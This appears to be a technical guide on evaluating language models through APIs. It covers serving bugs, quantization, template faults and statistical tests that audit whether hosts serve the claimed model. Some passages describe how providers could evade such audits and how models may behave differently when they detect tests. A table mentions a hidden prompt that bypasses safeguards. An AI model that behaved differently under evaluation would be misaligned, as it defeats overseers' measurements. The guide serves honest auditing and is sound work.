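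The remedy is to use kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test by Thinking Machines Lab on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the lab had not put much effort into optimising the kernels. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work and announced deterministic inference for SGLang, a widely used open-source inference program. An evaluator can turn on such a mode for a reference copy, but only the provider can do so on its own endpoint. Without it, two different replies at temperature zero are poor evidence that they came from different models, and anyone who recomputes a logged reply has to allow for small differences.

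### Bugs and changed defaults

Rounding differences are normal, but bugs in the same layers can do more damage and be nearly as hard to notice. When the fault that misrouted Claude Sonnet 4 requests began in August 2025, it would have sent about four of an evaluator's 500 prompts to the wrong servers. Even if all four had failed as a result, the score would have dropped by less than a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

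The damage was uneven, however. Anthropic explains that its routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Around 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, while the others noticed nothing. In a test of long coding tasks, the same routing could have spoiled whole tasks.

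The other two bugs didn't affect Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms. One was a misconfiguration on the servers that use Google's TPU chips, which caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters and obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

In December 2024, engineers at Anthropic noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. Some steps of the calculation ran at 16 bits and others at 32, so they could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they fixed the mismatch. They did not know that it had also been hiding the compiler bug, which sometimes made a fast approximate method for finding the top tokens return completely wrong results. Whether this happened depended on the batch size, which operations ran before and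 after, and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The company confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

Why did the developer's own evaluations miss all this? Part of Anthropic's answer is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades only the final answer gives it full marks. The company also concedes that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed from one platform to the next. Users' complaints did much of the detective work. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, which is where the routing fault was. (Some memory faults may not even be the provider's own doing, if another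 tenant on the same machine can induce them.)

In April 2026 the company had to explain another decline, this time with nothing wrong in the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in Claude Code and related products:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the program sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. Users preferred the better answers, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
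- From 26 March a new feature was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. It instead did so on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had made its earlier edits. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of evaluations then turned up a 3% drop on one of them, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

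The idle-session bug got through code review, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product. An outside evaluation could easily miss it too, since a script that sends one question after another never leaves a session idle for an hour. An evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 through the API that spring could have published an accurate score that didn't match what Claude Code users were getting.

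### Templates and tool calls on other hosts

A further problem with open-weight models is that their developer may never see the software that runs them. Tool calls are especially easy for this software to break. To use a tool such as a search engine, a model writes a request in a fixed format, which the serving software has to recognise, read and pass on. A mistake in the chat template or in the *parser*, which reads the request, can make a capable model appear unable to use tools.

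Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, built a test to check how other hosts serve them. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test replays a fixed set of prompts on a host's endpoint, then compares the tool calls and the reason each reply ended against a baseline from Moonshot's own API. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer running the test on Kimi K2 with vLLM, a popular open-source inference program. Across about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's API had produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones, while the same model on vLLM produced only 218 valid calls.

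The engineer built a prompt by hand and sent it to a lower-level endpoint that skips vLLM's template step. Most of the failures disappeared, so the template step had to be at fault. vLLM had been leaving off the last piece of the template, which marks the start of the model's turn. Without it, the model carried on the conversation as plain text. The piece was missing because vLLM had dropped the setting that adds it. For security, vLLM passes on only settings that the template function explicitly declares, and Kimi's function didn't declare that setting.

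Two smaller faults remained. If an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template inserted that list into the prompt as literal text. The parser also discarded any tool call whose identifier differed slightly from the official format, even when the rest of the call was correct.

After fixes to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls were still invalid, in some cases because the model called a tool from earlier in the conversation that the current request didn't offer. This happens less on Moonshot's API because a component called the Enforcer restricts the model to calling the tools on offer. The API also corrects badly formatted identifiers in the conversation before the model reads them. The official API's perfect record is therefore partly due to the software around the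 model. It is a sensible standard for hosts to meet, but the rate of zero invalid calls would mislead an evaluator who wanted to know how often Kimi K2 itself produces them.

Wrong sampling settings can distort benchmark scores as much as broken templates. After Moonshot AI released K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, users kept reporting strange benchmark scores. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot responded by making its own API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. It then saw a stark difference between a third-party API and its own on one public benchmark, and further testing showed that such differences were widespread among hosts. *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot's project page, scores hosts on whether they trigger tool calls in the same cases as the official API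 and whether those calls are well formed. Its test of K2 Thinking dates from November 2025.

With a later model, Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI released a broader version with six checks. The first confirms that a host enforces the required settings, and the host must pass it before the others can run. A five-minute test of reading text in images detects gross faults in image handling, and a harder visual test checks how the host prepares images for the model. Another test uses competition mathematics and allows 98,304 tokens per answer, because some caching bugs and losses from quantization show up only in long outputs. The official API scores 98.4%. A host with a lower output limit would also score lower, because it would cut off some of the working before the answer. The last two checks cover tool calls and full coding tasks, although Moonshot hasn't released the coding test publicly.

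Running all the tests in sequence took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. That is manageable for a host, but a lot for an evaluator who only wants to check one endpoint. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it is grading, though anyone can rerun the public tests, and the company plans to publish a leaderboard of the results.

### Updates under the same name

Sometimes the model does change while its name stays the same, but even then a lower score can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known example, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its coding answers that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

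Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, soon objected that neither result showed a loss of ability. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test tried to run the marks as part of the code. In the prime-number test, every number was prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried other numbers, they found that the March version labelled nearly every number prime and the June version almost none, without either actually checking. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to the test, and the drop was smaller, from 84% in March to 51% in June.

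The model's behaviour did change, even though the objection is right about ability. A program that ran GPT-4's code directly would have broken in June, however good the code was. The study could distinguish the two versions only because OpenAI offered each under a dated name. For customers who used the plain name "gpt-4", the newer version replaced the older one.

### Telling the causes apart

Most of these causes have a symptom that an evaluator can look for, and a control that can be run without the provider's help.

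| Cause | What the evaluator sees | Control that separates it from a change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Similar averages but different answers to individual prompts; in some small models, fewer refusals | For open weights, run the same prompts on a reference copy at full precision and at the suspected one |
| Rounding that varies with the batch | Replies at temperature zero that agree for a while and then diverge | Repeat each prompt to measure the normal spread; on a reference copy, check that batch-invariant kernels remove it |
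| Routing or compiler fault | Bad replies that cluster by hour, session or platform; stray characters or syntax errors | Send the same prompts by another route and at other times |
| Changed product default or system prompt | The product gets worse while the API doesn't | Run the same tasks through the API with every setting stated |
| Template or parser fault | Missing or malformed tool calls; replies that carry on the user's text | Build the prompt by hand, send it to a lower-level endpoint and read the raw output |
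| Wrong sampling settings | Lower scores on one host, even with correct templates | Set temperature and top-p explicitly, and check whether the host rejects values it shouldn't accept |
| Limit on context or output | Replies that stop before the answer | Raise the limit and rerun the replies that were cut off |
| Update under the same name | A score that shifts on one date and stays there | Run dated versions side by side, and regrade saved replies with a grader that ignores formatting |

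## Planning, running and reporting an evaluation through an API

Evaluators have to plan most of these controls before sending the first request. They can't show that the bad replies all came in one hour if they didn't log times, and they can't later read a tool call that the parser discarded if they saved only the scores.

### Before the first request

The evaluator should start by writing down the claim and the decision that depends on it. Suppose an official wants to know whether the weights of open-weight model X would help an attacker who downloaded them. This requires testing the weights, served well and without filters. If a company instead wants to know which of two hosts sells the better version of X for finding flaws in its own code, it needs to test the two endpoints as they are, with whatever filters and shortcuts the hosts have added.

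*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It builds on a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidance treats preregistration as best practice, which means agreeing on the experiments, and even drafting the report of results, before work on the model begins. Preregistration takes staff time and leaves less room to investigate unexpected results, but without it readers can't tell whether the evaluator chose the benchmark or the host after seeing the scores.

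How an evaluator should access a model depends on the claim being made. If the claim is about the weights, and the weights are public, the evaluator should run the model directly rather than buy access. This requires enough GPUs and someone who can configure them, but it rules out the provider's filters and other customers as explanations for a result. Faults in the serving software remain possible, and the Network considers them a particular risk when evaluators host a model themselves.

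Where the endpoint allows it, an evaluator who buys access should specify the dated model version, the region, the provider and every sampling setting, even those whose current defaults look fine. The evaluator should also turn off gateway fallback so that one score doesn't mix several serving stacks. Tech Trenches, a software blog, recommends gateways for keeping a product running when providers fail.

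Without fallback, a run will sometimes stall. Tech Trenches reports four incidents of elevated errors at Anthropic in under two days in October 2026. The evaluator has to wait, re-send the failed requests to the same endpoint and count them separately from wrong answers. The evaluator also has to keep the gateway software at one version, because in 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular gateway program, and stole users' credentials the second time.

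A trial run on two to five items costs almost nothing and can reveal problems such as a length limit that cuts answers off. If the evaluator also wants to improve the prompts, the Network advises using separate items for that, and suggests setting aside 70–80% of the set as a starting point. With 500 items, that leaves 100 to 150 for the final score and roughly doubles its margin of error. An evaluator who can settle the prompts in advance may do better to keep nearly all 500 for the final score.

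### What to keep in the log

The log should hold each request exactly as the script sent it and each reply exactly as it arrived, before any testing software parses it. That includes headers, times, token counts, the reason each reply ended, and the model and provider names returned. The Network also recommends recording the version of the evaluation code, the scoring settings and the replies of any model that graded the answers, and tagging each run so that nobody later mistakes a debugging run for a final one.

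A log of 1,500 replies of 10,000 tokens each takes up only about 60 megabytes. Keeping it secure is harder than storing it, because it may contain private test items and hazardous answers. It should not contain the secret key.

Routine metadata fields in a response are often useful. The provider can use the request identifier from the headers to trace a disputed reply. Token counts can reveal text the evaluator didn't write. For an open-weight model, the evaluator can count the tokens in the prompt and its template. If the provider bills for 300 more on every request, a hidden system prompt is a likely reason. But the provider supplies these counts, so a matching count is only weak evidence that no text was added.

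### Control items and repeats

A *control item* is a question whose usual outcome the evaluator already knows from a reference copy or earlier runs. If an evaluator sends 50 control items with each day's requests and model X normally gets 98% of them right, one failure a day is normal. If the evaluator investigates whenever there are five or more failures in a day, false alarms will occur on about one day in 300.

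The rule catches a fault more often when the fault affects more requests. If a fault spoils every reply it affects, the rule catches it on about 95% of days when it affects 16% of requests, as Anthropic's routing fault did at its worst. At 0.8%, the share that fault affected initially, the rule catches it on about 1% of days. Easy questions also don't reveal small losses of quality, so the set needs some that the model gets right only about half the time, though these take more repeats to interpret. It should also include a few long documents, long answers and tool calls.

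A control model helps distinguish a change in the endpoint from a fault in the test. Tech Trenches describes LiveNerf, an open-source tracker that puts the same 78 hard questions to Claude Opus 5.5 every day through Claude Code and runs a control model alongside. If both scores fell on the same day, there would be good reason to suspect the tracker's own setup. But LiveNerf fixes the reasoning effort, so it wouldn't detect a change in the default effort. Its author also thinks eight of the answer keys look wrong.

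The main items also need to be repeated across days, regions and accounts. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study in which researchers ran each task five times and found that the same agent frequently got different outcomes under identical conditions. Two systems can both score 70% even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. The pattern of failures can help an evaluator working through an API identify the cause. An item that fails every time may be too hard for the model, or a filter may be blocking it. If items fail only at certain times, such as Tuesday evenings, the endpoint is a more likely cause.

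The price of an evaluation depends mostly on the length of the replies. In May 2026, CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, listed DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. Sending 500 items to each of two endpoints, plus 50 controls to each on five days, makes 1,500 requests. At 1,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens per request, these would cost about $55 at DeepSeek's prices, including $18 for the controls. If every request were a long agentic task that used a million output tokens, the total would exceed $5,000. The Network does not say which steps an evaluator short of money should keep. Fixed settings and full logs seem the obvious ones, since they cost almost nothing.

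### Ordinary-looking traffic and unseen items

Test traffic should look as much like ordinary use as possible. The evaluator can use an account with no visible link to a testing organisation, spread requests over the day, and remove headings such as "Question 17 of 500". The Network says that a model may react to such cues even when its replies never mention a test.

Disguising an evaluation has drawbacks. Reworded questions may no longer give scores comparable with published ones, and using an unlinked account may breach the provider's terms. An evaluator using such an account also can't get the filter-free versions that developers sometimes give to testers they know. An evaluator who wants to measure both the model's ability and what customers receive therefore needs two runs, one as a known tester and one as an ordinary customer.

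The evaluator should withhold some items from every provider until the final run, because a provider can keep and study whatever it receives. Without such items, a high score might only mean that the developer trained on the questions or that the provider recognised them. The evaluator could hold back 100 of the 500 items and use them to check a surprising result. Once used, those items are no longer unseen, so someone has to write replacements.

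CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the choice of test can matter. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, the model scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, the scores were 44% and 60%. Prior exposure to the public problems could explain part of the wider gap, but the two tests also measure different skills. DeepSeek's model also trailed by 14 points on a public set of hacking challenges, so the fact that PortBench is unpublished can't be the whole explanation. CAISI had at least committed to its suite of tests in advance.

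NIST (2026) has also launched a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data inside an environment NIST controls. This helps when a developer is willing to hand over the model, but if the model stays with the provider, keeping the test data secret takes special hardware.

### Comparing two endpoints on the same items

Suppose the 500 items have gone to two endpoints that both advertise model X. Endpoint A gets 350 right, or 70%, and endpoint B gets 330, or 66%. If each had answered its own random sample of 500 questions, the standard error of the 4-point gap would be

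$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{500} + \frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{500}} \approx 0.029,$$

or about 3 points. The gap is only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

But A and B answered the same questions, so the evaluator can compare them item by item.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 305 | 45 |
| A wrong | 25 | 125 |

On 430 questions both endpoints were right or both were wrong, and these don't favour either. The other 70 do. If the endpoints were equally good, each of the 70 would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results like these, compares the two counts:

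$$z = \frac{45 - 25}{\sqrt{45 + 25}} \approx 2.4.$$

If the endpoints were equally good, a gap this large in either direction would occur only about 2% of the time. The standard error of the gap falls to about 1.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of 0.7 to 7.3 points. Matching that precision with separate samples would take nearly 1,600 questions per endpoint. The calculation needs the result for every item, so readers could not do it if the evaluator published only the two scores, 70% and 66%.

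The evaluator has found that A did better than B on questions like these, over the days of the test. B's host might be running lower precision, a broken template or a different model, and the figure would be 2.4 in every case. Suppose that 20 of the 45 answers only B got wrong were cut off at the length limit. If raising the limit makes all 20 correct and doesn't change A's results, the endpoints tie at 350 correct answers, and the length limit caused the whole gap.

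Even a claim that endpoint A did better than endpoint B is reliable only if the requests to both were sent at similar times. If all of A's requests went out in the morning and all of B's in the evening, the time of day might explain the difference in scores. Each question should therefore go to both endpoints within a few minutes, in random order. It also helps to send the question set to A twice, on different days. If A's Monday and Thursday results differ by as much as A's differ from B's, the evaluator needs to explain why A is unstable before interpreting the difference between A and B.

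Comparing many hosts also raises the chance of a false positive. Ten identical endpoints make 45 pairs, and about two of those would appear to differ by chance at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Five runs of 500 questions still cover only 500 separate questions, so the analysis needs to account for the repeats. The simplest way is to average the runs for each question and then compare the averages. NIST's report AI 800-3 recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate the difficulty of each question as well as the accuracy of each AI model. NIST tried this method on results from 22 AI models and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

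### How NIST and CAISI handle serving

NIST's own guidance is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026, and the Network's guidance still linked to that version in July. CAISI's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices in three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the Princeton comment, the draft recommends considering item-level results alongside averages and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

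The Network's document warns that providers may serve the same model with "materially different capabilities", and recommends that evaluators record the provider and any known serving details. To catch degraded serving, it also recommends comparing results from a small trial with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This is a sensible check for accidental degradation, but a provider that recognises tests could evade it.

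CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models differ in how much they disclose about serving. (CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.) For its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, CAISI ran the weights itself. The censorship it found therefore appeared to be in the model, because there was no outside service to add a filter, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains. When CAISI (2025) evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, it didn't state in its published summary how it had served the model, and it referred readers to the DeepSeek report for its methods.

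CAISI served DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud GPUs with the developer's recommended settings. It describes its serving methods most fully in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese open-weight model. CAISI downloaded the Z.ai and DeepSeek weights, ran them on its own cloud-based servers and sent nothing to the developers' APIs or to third-party hosts. It cautions that those APIs might give different results, especially on safeguards. It used an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version, based on a listing on OpenRouter. The self-hosted test therefore still relied on a provider's label for one of its settings.

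To rule out serving errors, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks. This check would catch a large fault, but it could miss a loss of 2 or 3 points because one benchmark, a set of science questions, had a standard error of 2 points. Neither benchmark would reveal a broken tool-call parser. Prompts made a larger difference, as GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics benchmarks without a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics.

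CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same report through APIs because it couldn't download them. It used versions with the system-level safeguards switched off for the capability tests and the public configuration for the safeguard tests. Comparing the American and Chinese models therefore requires trusting CAISI's own servers for the Chinese models and the developers' endpoints for the American ones. The report doesn't describe any check of which model those endpoints served.

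The access route is hardest to work out for Kimi K3. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July 2026, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and they don't state whose servers they used. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

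The Kimi K3 assessment also reports a score of 24% for GLM-5.2 on that benchmark. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. The difference may have a simple cause, such as a different number of attempts, but the assessment doesn't explain it.

### A results statement

A short statement beside the score can prevent much of this guesswork. Ferrara describes naming the deployed configuration as "a small, cheap, and specific ask". For the invented comparison of A and B, the statement might read:

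> From 14 to 18 September 2026, we sent 500 coding questions to two hosts that sell the open-weight model X. Host A answered 350 correctly (70%) and host B answered 330 (66%), a gap of 4 points with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 7.3. Of the 70 questions that only one host got right, A got 45 and B got 25. We called each host directly in its US East region, not through a gateway that could fall back to another host. Every request named the 1 September version of X and set the temperature to 1.0, top-p to 0.95 and the output limit to 32,000 tokens. We added no system prompt or tools. Each question went to both hosts once, within ten minutes and in random order. We re-sent 11 requests after server errors and did not count the errors as wrong answers. No reply reached the output limit. Each day we also sent both hosts 50 control questions, of which X normally answers 98% correctly, and neither host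 got more than three wrong on any day. On two days we repeated the controls from a second account with no visible link to us, and the results were similar. We had not sent either host any of the 500 questions before this test, but both have them now. Host B advertises 8-bit weights, and host A doesn't disclose its precision. We did not compare either host with a reference copy, so we have not established which weights each host used or why B scored lower. We assume that each host served one system throughout the test and treated our accounts like those of other customers. We have no evidence about other regions, prompts longer than 4,000 tokens, or either host after 18 September.

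## Testing an endpoint against a reference copy of the weights

Hosts A and B both sell model X, which is open-weight, so the evaluator could also check which weights they used. The evaluator downloads model X, runs it as a reference copy, and sends the same prompts to the copy and to a host. Even an honest host's replies will seldom match the copy's exactly, so the evaluator has to use a statistical test to compare how often different replies occur.

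### Measuring the difference between two sets of replies

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University describe one such test in *Model Equality Testing*, and researchers still use it as a baseline for newer ones. In their main experiments, the auditor takes 25 prompts, each a 100-character fragment of Wikipedia text in one of five languages, and asks for a continuation of up to 50 tokens. The auditor collects 250 replies from the endpoint and 250 from the reference copy, an average of ten per prompt from each.

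The test needs a *kernel*, a rule for scoring how similar two replies are. The Hamming kernel counts the positions where two replies to the same prompt have the same token. If each word is one token, "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" match at three of the four positions.

An honest endpoint's replies should resemble the reference replies about as closely as the reference replies resemble each other. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how far this fails to hold:

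$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)].$$

Here $k$ is the kernel, $a$ and $a'$ are two replies from the reference copy, $b$ and $b'$ are two from the endpoint, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such pairs.

Suppose the test uses one prompt, and every reply is a single token, Yes or No. The reference copy returns Yes with probability 0.7 and No with probability 0.3, while the endpoint returns each with probability 0.5. Two reference replies match with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Two endpoint replies match with probability 0.5, and a reference reply matches an endpoint reply with probability 0.5. The squared MMD is therefore $0.58 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.08$.

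In a limited sample, the estimate will rarely be exactly zero, even if the endpoint and the reference serve the same model. To see how large a value chance alone can produce, the auditor can pool all the replies, shuffle the labels "endpoint" and "reference" many times, and recompute the statistic after each shuffle. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 1.2%, and an auditor who accepts a 5% false positive rate would flag the endpoint.

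A kernel that scored only identical replies would be nearly useless here, because 250 long replies may contain no duplicates. The Hamming kernel instead compares how often each token occurs at each position. In principle, it could miss a model that matches the reference on these frequencies but combines the tokens differently.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin tried the test on five models with known alterations: 4-bit weights, 8-bit weights, 16-bit weights in place of 32-bit ones, and a watermark, which is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The median power was 77.4% at a 5% false positive rate. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but few evaluators would mind this weakness.

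However, that figure comes from comparing tokens, and commercial APIs often return only text. The test loses power when the auditor has to compare characters. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it still caught 4-bit weights every time, but it caught the watermark only 32% of the time and 8-bit weights 7% of the time, hardly more often than it would flag an honest host. It was much better at detecting a different model, catching every swap between unrelated models and about three-quarters of the swaps between some close relatives in the Llama family.

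### An audit of 31 commercial endpoints

In summer 2024 the same researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to four of Meta's Llama models. To avoid failing a host merely for using 16-bit weights, they flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. They also lowered the false positive rate to 1%, ran each test on ten sets of replies, and required at least five to show a difference.

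The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's four, two of Groq's four, and one each at Fireworks AI and Replicate. All endpoints at Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI and Anyscale passed. Together AI had said publicly that it quantized models, so either the quantization was mild or the test was too weak to detect it. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, and the paper discloses this and states that the researchers shared nothing with any of the providers before publication. Each audit cost at most a dollar in API fees.

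Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was, at an estimated distance of 0.03 for both. The published samples suggest that sampling settings could explain this distance without a swapped model. One prompt was the start of a citation for a book of interviews with veterans of horror films. All three Perplexity replies printed in the paper give the same publisher and the year 1988, while the three from Meta's weights all differ. Perplexity's endpoint seems to have produced less varied text, which a lower temperature or a tighter top-p cutoff could cause. The researchers requested a temperature of 1 but could not check that the host applied it.

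A large distance also doesn't necessarily mean a lower score. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. For example, two versions of a model can both fail nearly every problem, one with plausible but incorrect code and the other with rows of exclamation marks. An evaluator who finds a mismatch still has to run the evaluation to learn whether it affects the score.

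### When only some requests go to another model

The Llama audit was best suited to finding providers that alter every reply. Providers that alter only a tenth of them are much harder to catch. In the one-token example, suppose the endpoint sends 90% of requests to the genuine model, which returns Yes with probability 0.7, and 10% to the substitute, which returns Yes with probability 0.5. Altogether it returns Yes with probability $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.68$. The gap in each probability has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.02, a factor of ten. But the squared MMD adds up the squares of these gaps, so it has shrunk from 0.08 to $0.02^2 + 0.02^2 = 0.0008$, a factor of a hundred. In general, if the provider substitutes a share $e$ of requests at random,

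$$\text{MMD}^2(\text{mixture}) = e^2 \times \text{MMD}^2(\text{full substitution}).$$

By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, an auditor needs about 90 replies each from the endpoint and the reference copy to have an 80% chance of catching the full substitution. The same chance of catching the 10% substitution requires about 8,400 from each.

Cai and colleagues measured this effect with real models by mixing replies from 8-bit and full-precision versions and running the MMD test on the mixture. On smaller models, the test detected even a complete switch to 8 bits less than 20% of the time. On larger models, it detected a complete switch more often, but when the 8-bit version produced only a fifth of the replies, the detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than chance. These figures are from the April 2025 version of their paper, which they later revised.

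They also tried several other ways to recognise a quantized model from its replies, none of which worked well:

- They trained text classifiers on 10,000 samples from each version of four models. Earlier work with the same setup had told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in one series with about 80%. Between full-precision and 8-bit versions, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, the same as guessing.
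- They compared benchmark scores. The version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On a set of difficult science questions the 8-bit version did better, with 33.2% against 29.6%. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature can also blame a low score on that.
- They set two models to pick the top-scoring token every time and sent 100 prompts to several APIs and to their own copies. The replies from the APIs never exactly matched the local ones.

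Log-probabilities looked more promising, because even a small change to the weights affects them. But they also shifted slightly when Cai and colleagues ran the same weights on a different GPU or with different inference software, especially in the first few tokens. The researchers consider log-probabilities the strongest software check available, but "not sufficiently accurate". They don't report a false positive rate or power for this check, so it's hard to say how much better it is than the MMD test. They consider attestation by the provider's hardware more robust, and it slowed their test server only slightly.

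These results were discouraging, but most of them concern 8-bit weights, which are designed to stay close to the original. They don't rule out a text test that detects larger changes, or one that works better when substitution is partial.

### Ranking each reply among a hundred others

A provider could also recognize the MMD test, because few ordinary customers send the same Wikipedia fragment ten times. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose asking the endpoint each question only once. Their questions come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so a provider would find them harder to distinguish from ordinary traffic.

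For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one reply from the endpoint and 100 from the reference copy, and uses the reference copy to score all 101. At each position in a reply, the copy ranks every token in its vocabulary from most to least likely. A reply's score is the average natural logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so a token ranked first contributes 0 and a token ranked 50th contributes about 3.9. If the endpoint's reply scores higher than 83 of the 100 reference replies, its percentile is 0.83. The auditor breaks ties at random.

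If the endpoint serves the same model, its reply is simply one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere among the others. Over 100 prompts, the percentiles should then be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are:

$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(p_j - \frac{j-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

Here $p_j$ is the $j$-th smallest percentile and $n$ is the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, a perfectly even spread would be 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on. A substitute that often uses tokens the reference copy ranks as unlikely produces too many percentiles near 1, which raises $W$.

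Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that use a substitute model for anywhere from none to all of their requests, and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that works no better than chance has an average power of about 0.05. The MMD test also used 100 requests to the endpoint, with ten replies to each of ten prompts.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
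| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| The right model with a hidden prompt that bypasses its safeguards | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The rank test is clearly better than the other test for some models and barely better for others. It uses far more local computing, since its 100 requests to the endpoint need 10,000 replies from the reference copy. Neither test reliably detects 8-bit weights. On live endpoints for the small Llama model, the rank test reported a difference in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. Zhu and colleagues don't establish what either host had changed.

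The rank test also needs many more prompts to detect partial substitution than complete substitution. If a provider substitutes a share $e$ of requests, the percentiles depart from an even spread by $e$ times as much as they would under complete substitution, and the test squares that departure. Zhu and colleagues prove that for small departures the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the departure, so detecting a 10% substitution takes roughly 100 times as many prompts as detecting a complete one. They haven't tried the test against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could send the genuine model any prompt on which the substitute's reply would stand out.

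### Counting replies that stay strange

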